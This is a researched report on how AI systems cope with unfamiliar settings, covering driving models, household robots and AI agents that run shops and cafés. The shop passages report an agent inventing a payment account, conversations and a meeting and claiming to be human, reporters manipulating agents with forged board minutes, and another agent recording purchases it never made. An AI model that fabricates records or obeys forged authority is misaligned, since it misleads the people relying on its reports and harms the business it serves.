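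The paper's main purpose was to make more footage usable for training. Dashcams film many rare events, but only from the front, and Alpamayo R1 needs several views at once. The OpenLongTail software estimates the car's motion from the front video and generates the missing side views. Training on NVIDIA's rare events with generated side views worked about as well as training with the real side views, with no collisions and a score of 0.748. For footage from ordinary consumer dashcams, Liu, Chen and colleagues show examples of generated views but no driving results. A generated view may also omit something that was beside the car, such as a cyclist.

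### Robots in homes absent from their training

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has tested general-purpose robot software in homes that were not in its training data. The software, described in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company ran it on wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web.

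The most realistic test took place in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They attempted each task ten times in each home, and the tasks usually took two to five minutes. A person gave a general instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model chose the individual steps.

Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes. But they scored the trials by progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. A robot that always failed to put one dish out of five in the sink would score 80% without ever finishing the task. On its website, Physical Intelligence described the model as "far from perfect".

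In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a successor, *π0.7* (2026). The company claims that it shows "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model combines skills from different tasks to do something new, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. However, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model couldn't operate an air fryer unless a person coached it step by step, and its training data contained similar episodes. The company concedes that it is hard to tell whether a task is really new to the model. This gets harder as the training data grows, because nobody can easily check everything in a very large collection.

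Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, used a stricter measure in September 2026. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and done no new training for them. The robots had, however, trained for the same tasks elsewhere.

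A 56% success rate is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar bedroom, but too low for a household to rely on. If each chore had a 56% chance of success and failures were independent, a robot would complete three chores in a row only about 18% of the time. The result also comes from the company itself. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, so outsiders can see some of the work, but only about eight minutes per home.

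The first household robots on sale will still need human help. Market Business News reports that 1X, a rival of Figure, advertises its $20,000 NEO robot with "basic autonomy", and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. An overall success rate for NEO would therefore measure the robot and its human helpers together, just as Waymo's crash rates measure its taxis together with their human helpers.

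### Tests by outside researchers

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three AI agents based on general-purpose language models. They ran the tests at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. In each comparison, two systems attempted the same task with the same robot, objects and starting arrangement, and the evaluators didn't know which system was which. None of the researchers works for Physical Intelligence or Figure.

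After 5,699 comparisons, the general-purpose agents were competitive with the specialised robot models, but every system struggled to complete tasks reliably. Such comparisons rank models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still fail most of its tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained each specialised model on the same 100 demonstrations of each task, which people had recorded at the test site by controlling the same robot remotely. Even after this training, no model completed any of the five tasks on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Figure's better results are consistent with this, because Figure has different hardware and its own training data.

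A model that did well on one robot often did worse on another. π0.5 came first on two of the robot arms, but GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model, came first on a third, cheaper arm. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The rankings without practice were also a poor predictor of the rankings after practice. A claim that one robot model generalises better than another therefore needs to specify the robot and the amount of practice.

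*RoboChallenge* (2025), an earlier set of tests on real robots, shows how far progress scores can exceed success rates. π0.5 had an average success rate of 43.7% and an average progress score of 62.2. When arranging paper cups, it scored 48 for progress without completing any trial. Under a "Generalist protocol", in which one model has to cover many tasks, its average success rate fell to 17.7%, and its success rate at placing shoes on a rack fell from 90% to zero.

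*X2Real* (2026) deliberately varied the scenes, as Fail2Drive did for driving, but tested simulated robots working at a table. All four models did worse in unfamiliar conditions. The success rate of wall-oss-preview, the researchers' own model, fell from 53.9% to 34.3%, a relative fall of 36%. Its progress score fell by only 16%, from 67.3 to 56.6. The robot seems to have still made some progress on its tasks but finished them less often.

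### Which ingredients improve generalisation

Developers hope that varied training data will keep models from learning shortcuts. A robot that practises in one kitchen can learn that the sink is on the left. If it practises in a hundred kitchens, that rule fails often enough that the robot has to learn to recognise sinks.

Black and colleagues tested this idea by training versions of π0.5 on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They adjusted the training so that each version saw the same number of different examples, because otherwise more locations would also have meant more data. They tested the versions in mock homes, which were new to the robots but easier to reset between trials than real homes. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and so did the models' ability to pick up the object a person had named.

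The experiment also included a version trained in the test homes themselves. It did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so for these four tasks, varied training data had removed most of the disadvantage of being in a new home. This is good evidence for varied data, though it comes from the model's developers and covers few chores.

Data from other robots also helped. When Black and colleagues removed from the training data either the recordings of fixed robot arms in many homes or the laboratory recordings of various robots, performance fell significantly, and it fell further when they removed both. A robot can apparently learn about handling cups from robots with different bodies.

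Figure's comparison supports the same conclusion. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials, but a version trained without Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. Figure says it kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same. The gap is too large to dismiss, but removing Index presumably also left the model with far less data, so the comparison can't establish whether recordings of people are especially useful or whether another large and varied dataset would have helped as much.

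Pretraining on language and images should help in a different way. A model that has learned from the web what a colander looks like might recognise one in a kitchen even if no robot in its training data has handled one. Black and colleagues removed the web data from π0.5's later training. This made no statistically significant difference to its performance on household tasks, but the model became worse at following instructions about kinds of object absent from the robot data, which fits the theory. However, every version of π0.5 started from a network that had already learned from web images and text, so the experiment tests only the effect of the additional web data, not that of the original pretraining.

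The effect of pretraining is no clearer in the driving results. Orion and SimLingo both build on language models, and in Fail2Drive they had the smallest and the second-largest relative falls in performance. They also differ in their cameras and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

Simulation provides practice that would be slow or dangerous in reality. Developers randomise conditions such as friction and the robot's weight, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained its low-level movement controller entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then transferred it directly to real robots. This shows that the method can produce a working controller, but measuring how much simulation contributes to success in unfamiliar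 homes would require a comparison with a controller trained some other way.

### Memorised patterns, poor perception or weak control

A robot or car might fail in a new scene because it relies on a memorised pattern, misperceives the scene, or can't carry out the right movement.

Memorised patterns best explain the driving models' failures. The simulator gave PlanT 2.0 the objects' positions, so it didn't have to detect anything, yet its success rate fell more than any other model's. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive at full speed. Weak control is unlikely to be the main problem, because the models could often steer around familiar obstacles on the same stretch of road.

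Perception did fail in some scenes, but these failures often also suggest that the models had memorised patterns. TransFuser++ failed to detect large obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. When the researchers parked cars at odd angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often reported them at the angle usual in CARLA. HiP-AD was more likely to detect animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than pigs or crocodiles. Better sensors alone would not correct these errors, because the sensors had recorded what was there, but the networks interpreting the data had learned a bias towards particular shapes and positions.

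The evidence on robots is more mixed. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested π0.5 by changing the instruction. The robot succeeded in all five trials when asked to put a doll in a basket, but failed in all five when the instruction described the doll as something a child sleeps with. Overall, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials on four tasks with plain instructions, but in none on four tasks that required world knowledge or a comparison, such as finding the smallest object.

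The robot could pick up the doll, so weak control can't explain that failure. π0.5 had probably learned to connect the names of objects with movements, without being able to use what its language model might know about dolls. The paper promotes a rival system, Pigey, which succeeded in every trial, so its authors had a reason to choose tasks that suit it. With only five trials per task, the exact rates are uncertain. But a fall from 95% to zero is too large to be luck, and the air-fryer test of π0.7 suggests a similar weakness, because that model needed a person to break the job into steps.

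Other failures look like problems of control. In *RoboChallenge*, π0.5 plugged in a network cable in only 20% of trials but had a progress score of 65, which suggests that it often completed most of the task and then failed at the precise final movement. Models failed the humanoid tests in *RoboColosseum* even though they had demonstrations from the same site and robot, so unfamiliar surroundings can't be the main cause. In Black and colleagues' experiment, the version of π0.5 that had trained in the test homes did about as well as the one that hadn't, so knowing the homes in advance did little to prevent the remaining mistakes.

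## AI agents given open-ended work on computers and in a small business

AI agents that work through software don't have to grip a cup or plug in a cable, so poor dexterity can't explain their failures. They run on language models, the kind of AI that people most often call general, and their work can be as open-ended as driving. A shopkeeper, for instance, can't list in advance everything that customers will ask for. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving an agent this kind of work in an experiment called Project Vend.

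### A shop that lost money

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed it for about a month. As Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to its customers, mostly Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

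Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also started a pre-order service after an employee suggested it. It refused requests for harmful goods.

The shop lost money mainly because of Claudius's prices. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. The cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free goods, and for a time it told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

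Claudius didn't reliably learn from these mistakes. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was a good point and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed the date was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which Anthropic's security team had explained the episode as a prank, and stopped claiming to be human. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion. A test of short, separate tasks would probably have missed it, because it arose after weeks of continuous operation.

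Anthropic blamed many of the failures on poor tools and on Claude's training as a helpful assistant. The second explanation describes a distribution shift. Agreeing to requests is a good habit in ordinary chats, where the person asking usually benefits and nobody loses, but a shopkeeper who agrees to every request for a discount will lose money.

### Newer models, better tools and different customers

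For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up report, also lists new tools that let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before it ordered. Claudius still had to check with a person before buying anything.

The business improved considerably. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic.

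A second agent, which acted as Claudius's chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It was a poor check on Claudius's decisions because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the better results. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved the results even if Claudius had stayed the same.

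The agents still made mistakes in situations nobody had prepared them for. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions. Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, stocked the machine and recorded its contents. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while a handful of people used it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, they persuaded it to set every price to zero and buy a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

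The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had the chief-executive agent, refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter presented it with forged board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

Reporters who are trying to break a system aren't typical customers, so the newsroom trial doesn't show how the agent would do in an ordinary office. But much the same setup had been running Anthropic's own shops with few loss-making weeks. Its success there depended partly on its customers, just as a driving system's success in Phoenix depends partly on conditions in Phoenix. Andon Labs and Anthropic suggested that the agent may also have failed in the newsroom because the growing history of messages filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), making it lose track of its goals.

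### From an office fridge to a shop and a café

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said of the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The article gives no sales figures or comparison with a human manager, and Petersson's company promotes the idea of AI-run businesses. But his claim is consistent with the improvement Anthropic reported six months earlier, and the failures of spring 2025 are a poor guide to how well newer agents can run a vending machine.

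Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had more trouble with a busier job. Before a conference that Fortune held that month, about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked Vendo to buy supplies for attendees. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said that the agents do well with one task but get overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

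Andon Labs has also had agents run whole businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge with a $100,000 budget. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid for the AI alone. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

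These figures can't include all of the shop's costs. If the budget shrank by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, Luna spent about $60,000. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. After rent and the AI costs, that leaves about $2,500 for stock and two full-time employees' pay. Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately, so the true loss is probably larger.

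A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm is also struggling. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running its agent, Mona, cost at least as much as the café took in.

Losses in the first few months are weak evidence against the agents, because many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money, and nobody has opened a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Specific mistakes are more informative. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It presumably had the general knowledge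 to avoid both orders but didn't apply it to this kitchen.

In its worst documented failure, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written after the shop opened, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its notes for a policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Luna had forgotten its own rule.

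A newer model showed the same weakness. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". The agent was too accommodating, as Claudius had been with discounts.

People also do more of the work than "AI-run" suggests. According to etailment, Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an employee who felt he was almost running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up, which did no harm because they could ignore the request. In the Knight Institute's terms, Luna's user is meant to be an observer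 but has sometimes had to act as an approver or even a collaborator.

The agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from Claude World, an unofficial site about Claude, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,018, compared with the previous record of $5,478, set by Google's Gemini 3. That is rapid progress, but the simulation leaves out problems such as employees who turn up late or a kitchen that lacks a stove. Comparing these results with Andon Market doesn't cleanly measure the deployment gap, because a gift shop is harder to run than a vending machine, even for people.

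### Complete jobs that people judge

A few shops are too small a sample for measuring how often agents succeed. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, covers 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals had already done each project for pay. The agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

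The best agent at launch, Manus, met the standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is a baseline, not a measure of what agents can do now. The strict standard is still useful because a client who orders an animated advert can't do much with one that stops halfway or comes in a file that won't open, even if most of the work is good.

OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, is more recent. At its launch in June 2026, the leading result was 20.6% of tasks completed in full. Later scores that give partial credit can look far higher without any improvement in the agents. To take an invented case, suppose that every task has 20 parts and an agent gets each part right 92.4% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial-credit score would be 92.4%, but it would complete only

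$$0.924^{20} \approx 20.6\%$$

of the tasks. Progress scores for robots differ from success rates in the same way. Partial credit is a fair measure if a person can cheaply finish the job, for example by correcting two entries in a spreadsheet. It is misleading if that person first has to check all 20 parts to find the mistakes.

Research is harder to grade because there is no checklist for whether an answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged both of the agents' results and rejected them. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

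This is a good test of open-ended work because the agents couldn't look up the answers and the judges knew the questions well. But the judges may have favoured their own approach, and there were only two cases. Even if judges accepted such work half the time, they would reject both results a quarter of the time. The test shows more clearly that building and running the experiments was not enough to produce research that experts would accept, which a benchmark that scored only the engineering would not have shown.

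### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each takes skilled people. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A horizon of five hours therefore means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. It doesn't mean the model can work unattended for five hours, and the model may finish much sooner than a person would.

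On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be about a tenth as long, at 27 minutes.

These two numbers are enough to work out the rest of the curve. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

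where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. With $h = 289$ minutes and $P(27) = 0.8$, $k$ is about 0.585. The curve then reaches 90% at about 7 minutes and 99% at about 7 seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the tasks can measure, and it shouldn't be taken literally. But it shows how little a 50% horizon tells us about the very high reliability that driving demands.

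The curve is also evidence about why the model fails. If it simply had a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of

$$289 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

The measured figure was 27 minutes, so the model failed on short tasks more often than this simple account predicts. Something other than length probably made some short tasks difficult for it.

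A 50% success rate is ambiguous in another way. The model might succeed on half of its attempts at any task of that length, or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the rest. In the first case, three independent attempts would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. In the second, retrying would never help. A user would want to know which tasks the model can do, and the horizon doesn't show this.

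Horizons have grown very quickly. The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), whose revised set of tasks gives Opus 4.5 a slightly longer horizon than the original set did. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
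| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The model that ran Anthropic's shop at a loss in spring 2025 had a time horizon of an hour. About a year later, the best model's time horizon was at least sixteen times as long.

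The exact values are less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short for such models, so the result for Mythos Preview is a lower limit. METR described its June measurements, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

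Reliability is improving along with task length. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, a 27-minute horizon would exceed three hours within a year. But METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and models are especially strong at software. Luna failed to enforce its attendance policy while running on a newer model than any in the table, so a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent will remember its own rules in a shop.

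### Undoing mistakes and building on them

An agent working on a computer can often undo a mistake. If its program fails a test, it can restore the previous version and try again, whereas a car that misjudges a gap in traffic can't retry. A success rate too low for driving can therefore be useful in programming, provided there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. A reliable automatic test makes this easy. Without one, a person has to check the work, and for research that may take nearly as long as doing it.

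But some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone. Claudius couldn't easily get back the cubes it had sold at a loss, and Anthropic's staff had to help it out of several awkward dealings with customers. Mistakes in software work can often be reversed, but an agent loses much of that advantage when it sends emails, spends money or dismisses employees.

Mistakes also build up over a long task, which they usually don't on the road. A car's sensors constantly update its view of the street, so a clumsy turn at one junction seldom affects the next. An agent depends much more on its own notes and earlier decisions. When Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made, anything that relied on those records would also go wrong, and the error could stay hidden until somebody looked for the goods.

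An agent's errors do less harm if it notices and repairs them. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. It would complete $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of such jobs. If it also caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step would rise to 99.9%, as if it made only a tenth as many errors, and it would complete about 90% of the jobs.

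Procedures helped Claudius more than a second agent did, possibly because they checked its guesses against outside facts, such as an item's cost before it quoted a price. The second agent, which acted as chief executive, mostly checked those guesses against the opinion of the same model.

An agent can usually wait longer for help than a driverless car can, but it will ask only if it detects a problem. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna did not treat this as a problem, so it had no reason to ask for help.

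## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ in how much could surprise the system, what a mistake could cost, and how far outsiders can check the results.

| Case | How open the setting was | Who or what handled surprises | Cost of an error | Measure | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Public streets in chosen areas, some freeways | Software, with advice from remote staff | Injury or death | Crashes per million miles; recalls | Fairly good, but the mileage comes from Waymo |
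| Cruise's taxis, 2023 | Public streets in chosen areas | Software; remote staff connected too late | Injury or death | Reconstruction of one crash | Fair; Cruise paid for the reports |
| Tesla's taxis | Public streets in chosen areas, mostly slow ones | Software, monitors in some cars, remote drivers | Injury or death | Crashes per mile | Weak; Tesla withholds some details |
| Driving models in simulation | Short routes with one change | The model alone | None | Share of routes completed | Good; other researchers can repeat the tests |
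| Household robots | Unfamiliar rooms, but set chores | The robot, sometimes with a human coach | Usually a mess or a breakage | Chores completed, or partial progress | Mixed; companies run many of the trials |
| Agents running shops | Real customers, suppliers and employees | The agent, with people stepping in | Lost money, unfair treatment of staff | Profit; individual decisions | Weak; the developers supply most of the figures |
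| Agents doing computer work | Set tasks, some with no single right answer | Mostly the agent alone | Usually wasted work | Share of jobs completed; time horizon | Fairly good; outside bodies run many of the tests |

The measures are too different to rank the systems by success rate. A taxi can have an excellent crash rate and still strand its passengers, whereas a robot succeeds only if it finishes the chore. Outsiders know most about the taxis because companies have to report their crashes. But crash reports don't cover a taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anybody, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus violations only after a media report of one incident.

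### Good averages and repeated errors

Waymo's recalls mostly concern particular situations. Geo News mentions earlier recalls over poles and over towed vehicles, whose movements the software could mispredict. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school-bus recall of December 2025 as the company's fourth in two years, and at least four more followed in 2026. Meanwhile, the taxis' injury rate stayed far below the benchmark for human drivers.

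*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) contrasts Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes with its trouble with tasks that people "manage pretty reliably". Both can be true, because a few dozen errors barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes by June 2026. If each of the 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes that year had added an injury crash to that total, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 80%.

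The same contrast appears in the other tests. PlanT 2.0 had the best success rate on familiar simulated routes but scored zero at roadworks without cones, and π0.5 could put a doll in a basket only if the instruction called it a doll. When a system keeps failing in one kind of situation, more training on other situations is unlikely to fix the error.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how badly the cars drive, because a remote update costs far less than bringing customers' cars into workshops.

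### Temporary rules and human authority

Many of Waymo's repeated errors involved temporary orders that override the usual traffic rules, such as when a bus driver extends a stop arm, a crew closes a lane with cones, or an officer holds back traffic. The software has to work out who may give such an order, what it covers and when it ends. Waymo's cars have mostly erred by giving the order too little weight or by ceasing to follow it too soon.

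The shop agents similarly failed to stick to their own rules. Claudius brought back discounts within days of ending them, and Luna lost track of its attendance policy. But agents have also deferred too readily, as when two of them believed forged board minutes and gave everything away. Making a system more obedient could therefore replace one error with another. For example, any prankster could stop a taxi that obeyed every raised hand.

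In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains that bystanders can't communicate with a Waymo car as they can with a human driver. His company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories that anyone there can redirect by grabbing the handlebar. This works well in a building where most people are presumably employees. On a public street, this kind of control would let strangers redirect a car as easily as the police could, so the car needs some way to tell them apart.

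### Fallbacks that depend on reading the situation

A fallback can do harm if the system has misread the situation. Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman underneath because its software had misclassified the impact. Requests for human help also depend on the system reading the situation correctly. Luna recorded no issue with an employee's lateness, so it didn't ask for advice.

Some of the more successful safeguards needed less interpretation, such as the wheel-slip check that stopped the Cruise taxi and the rule that made Claudius research costs before every quote. Such checks also run when nothing is wrong, which does little harm if they only delay a price quote. But a car that stopped at every odd wheel reading could cause crashes, so developers can use simple checks more freely where a pause is harmless.

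### How much comes from restricted scope

Developers also make systems more reliable by choosing where the systems operate. Waymo runs its taxis only in areas it has mapped in detail. strangecosmos suspects that engineers also tailor the software to individual streets, which would be impractical worldwide, but has seen no definite confirmation.

Waymo's recent growth is evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion. According to Brooks, the company served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts the number at 15 by late October. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads before it opens in a new city. If engineers had to rework the software for every street, tripling the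 number of cities in about a year would be very hard. But Waymo's published crash comparison covers only five metropolitan areas, so it can't show whether the taxis drive as well in the newer ones.

Claudius's better results also depended on a restricted setting, though an informal one, because its regular customers had grown tired of haggling.

### One fault in thousands of cars

In its summer filing on roadworks, Waymo told NHTSA it estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect. Every car could therefore make the mistake, though not necessarily at every closure. A group of human drivers would differ more in what they noticed and how they reacted.

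Suppose that 20 vehicles reach the same unusual closure one after another. If each has a human driver who independently has a 1% chance of driving in, an average of 0.2 vehicles will enter, and three or more will enter at only about one such closure in 1,000. If the vehicles are instead driverless taxis whose software misreads one closure in 100 in the same way every time, the average is still 0.2, but all 20 will enter at one closure in 100. The real difference is smaller, because each taxi arrives in slightly different traffic and human drivers sometimes follow one another into a closure.

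Two fleets can have the same average error rate but pose very different risks to a road crew, because a crew might be able to stop one stray car but not many in a row.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo took 13 days to install the June update on every car capable of driverless operation. A company can limit the damage from a faulty release by installing it on a small part of the fleet first, but a fault that appears only in rare situations may go unnoticed until the wider release. Restricting what some cars do can also limit how many are affected. For example, the roadworks recall excluded cars that weren't capable of driverless freeway trips.

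Copies of a language model share weaknesses in the same way. Claudius's chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius, so it was a poor check on Claudius's decisions. A supervisor running on a different model might have caught more of the bad ones, unless its training had also made it accommodating.

### Stopping, undoing mistakes and comparing with people

Stopping is usually safe for a household robot or a shop agent but can be dangerous for a car in traffic. This difference affects how good a system must be before it is useful. Brooks writes that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Homes are cluttered and varied, but a cleaning robot that gets stuck under a sofa does no harm. He has seen no solid demonstration of a robot that can help an elderly person in and out of bed, a task in which stopping halfway could injure someone.

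Whether a mistake can be undone depends more on the job than on the kind of system. In the interview that strangecosmos quotes, Andrej Karpathy compares production software with driving because a security flaw could expose the personal data of millions of people. Much casual programming carries no such risk. A coding agent could therefore be good enough to write a prototype but not to release changes to a bank's software without review.

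AI systems can be compared fairly with people on injury crashes and on computer jobs that professionals have also done. No comparable human rate exists for entering closed lanes, and nobody has opened a shop like Luna's with a human manager. Household chores don't need a precise benchmark yet, because most adults can tidy a living room or fold a towel whenever they try, and a robot that finishes about half of its chores is clearly worse.

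### Cost, regulation and caution

Deployment can be slow for reasons other than weak competence. A company with excellent software might have few cars on the road because they are expensive or because it lacks permits. It might also fear lawsuits, or fear that the public won't forgive any serious mistake.

strangecosmos argues that Waymo would have far more cars if it had solved self-driving. It had about 2,000 in its commercial fleet in August 2025, despite deals announced in 2018 for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Production capacity therefore doesn't seem to have been the limit.

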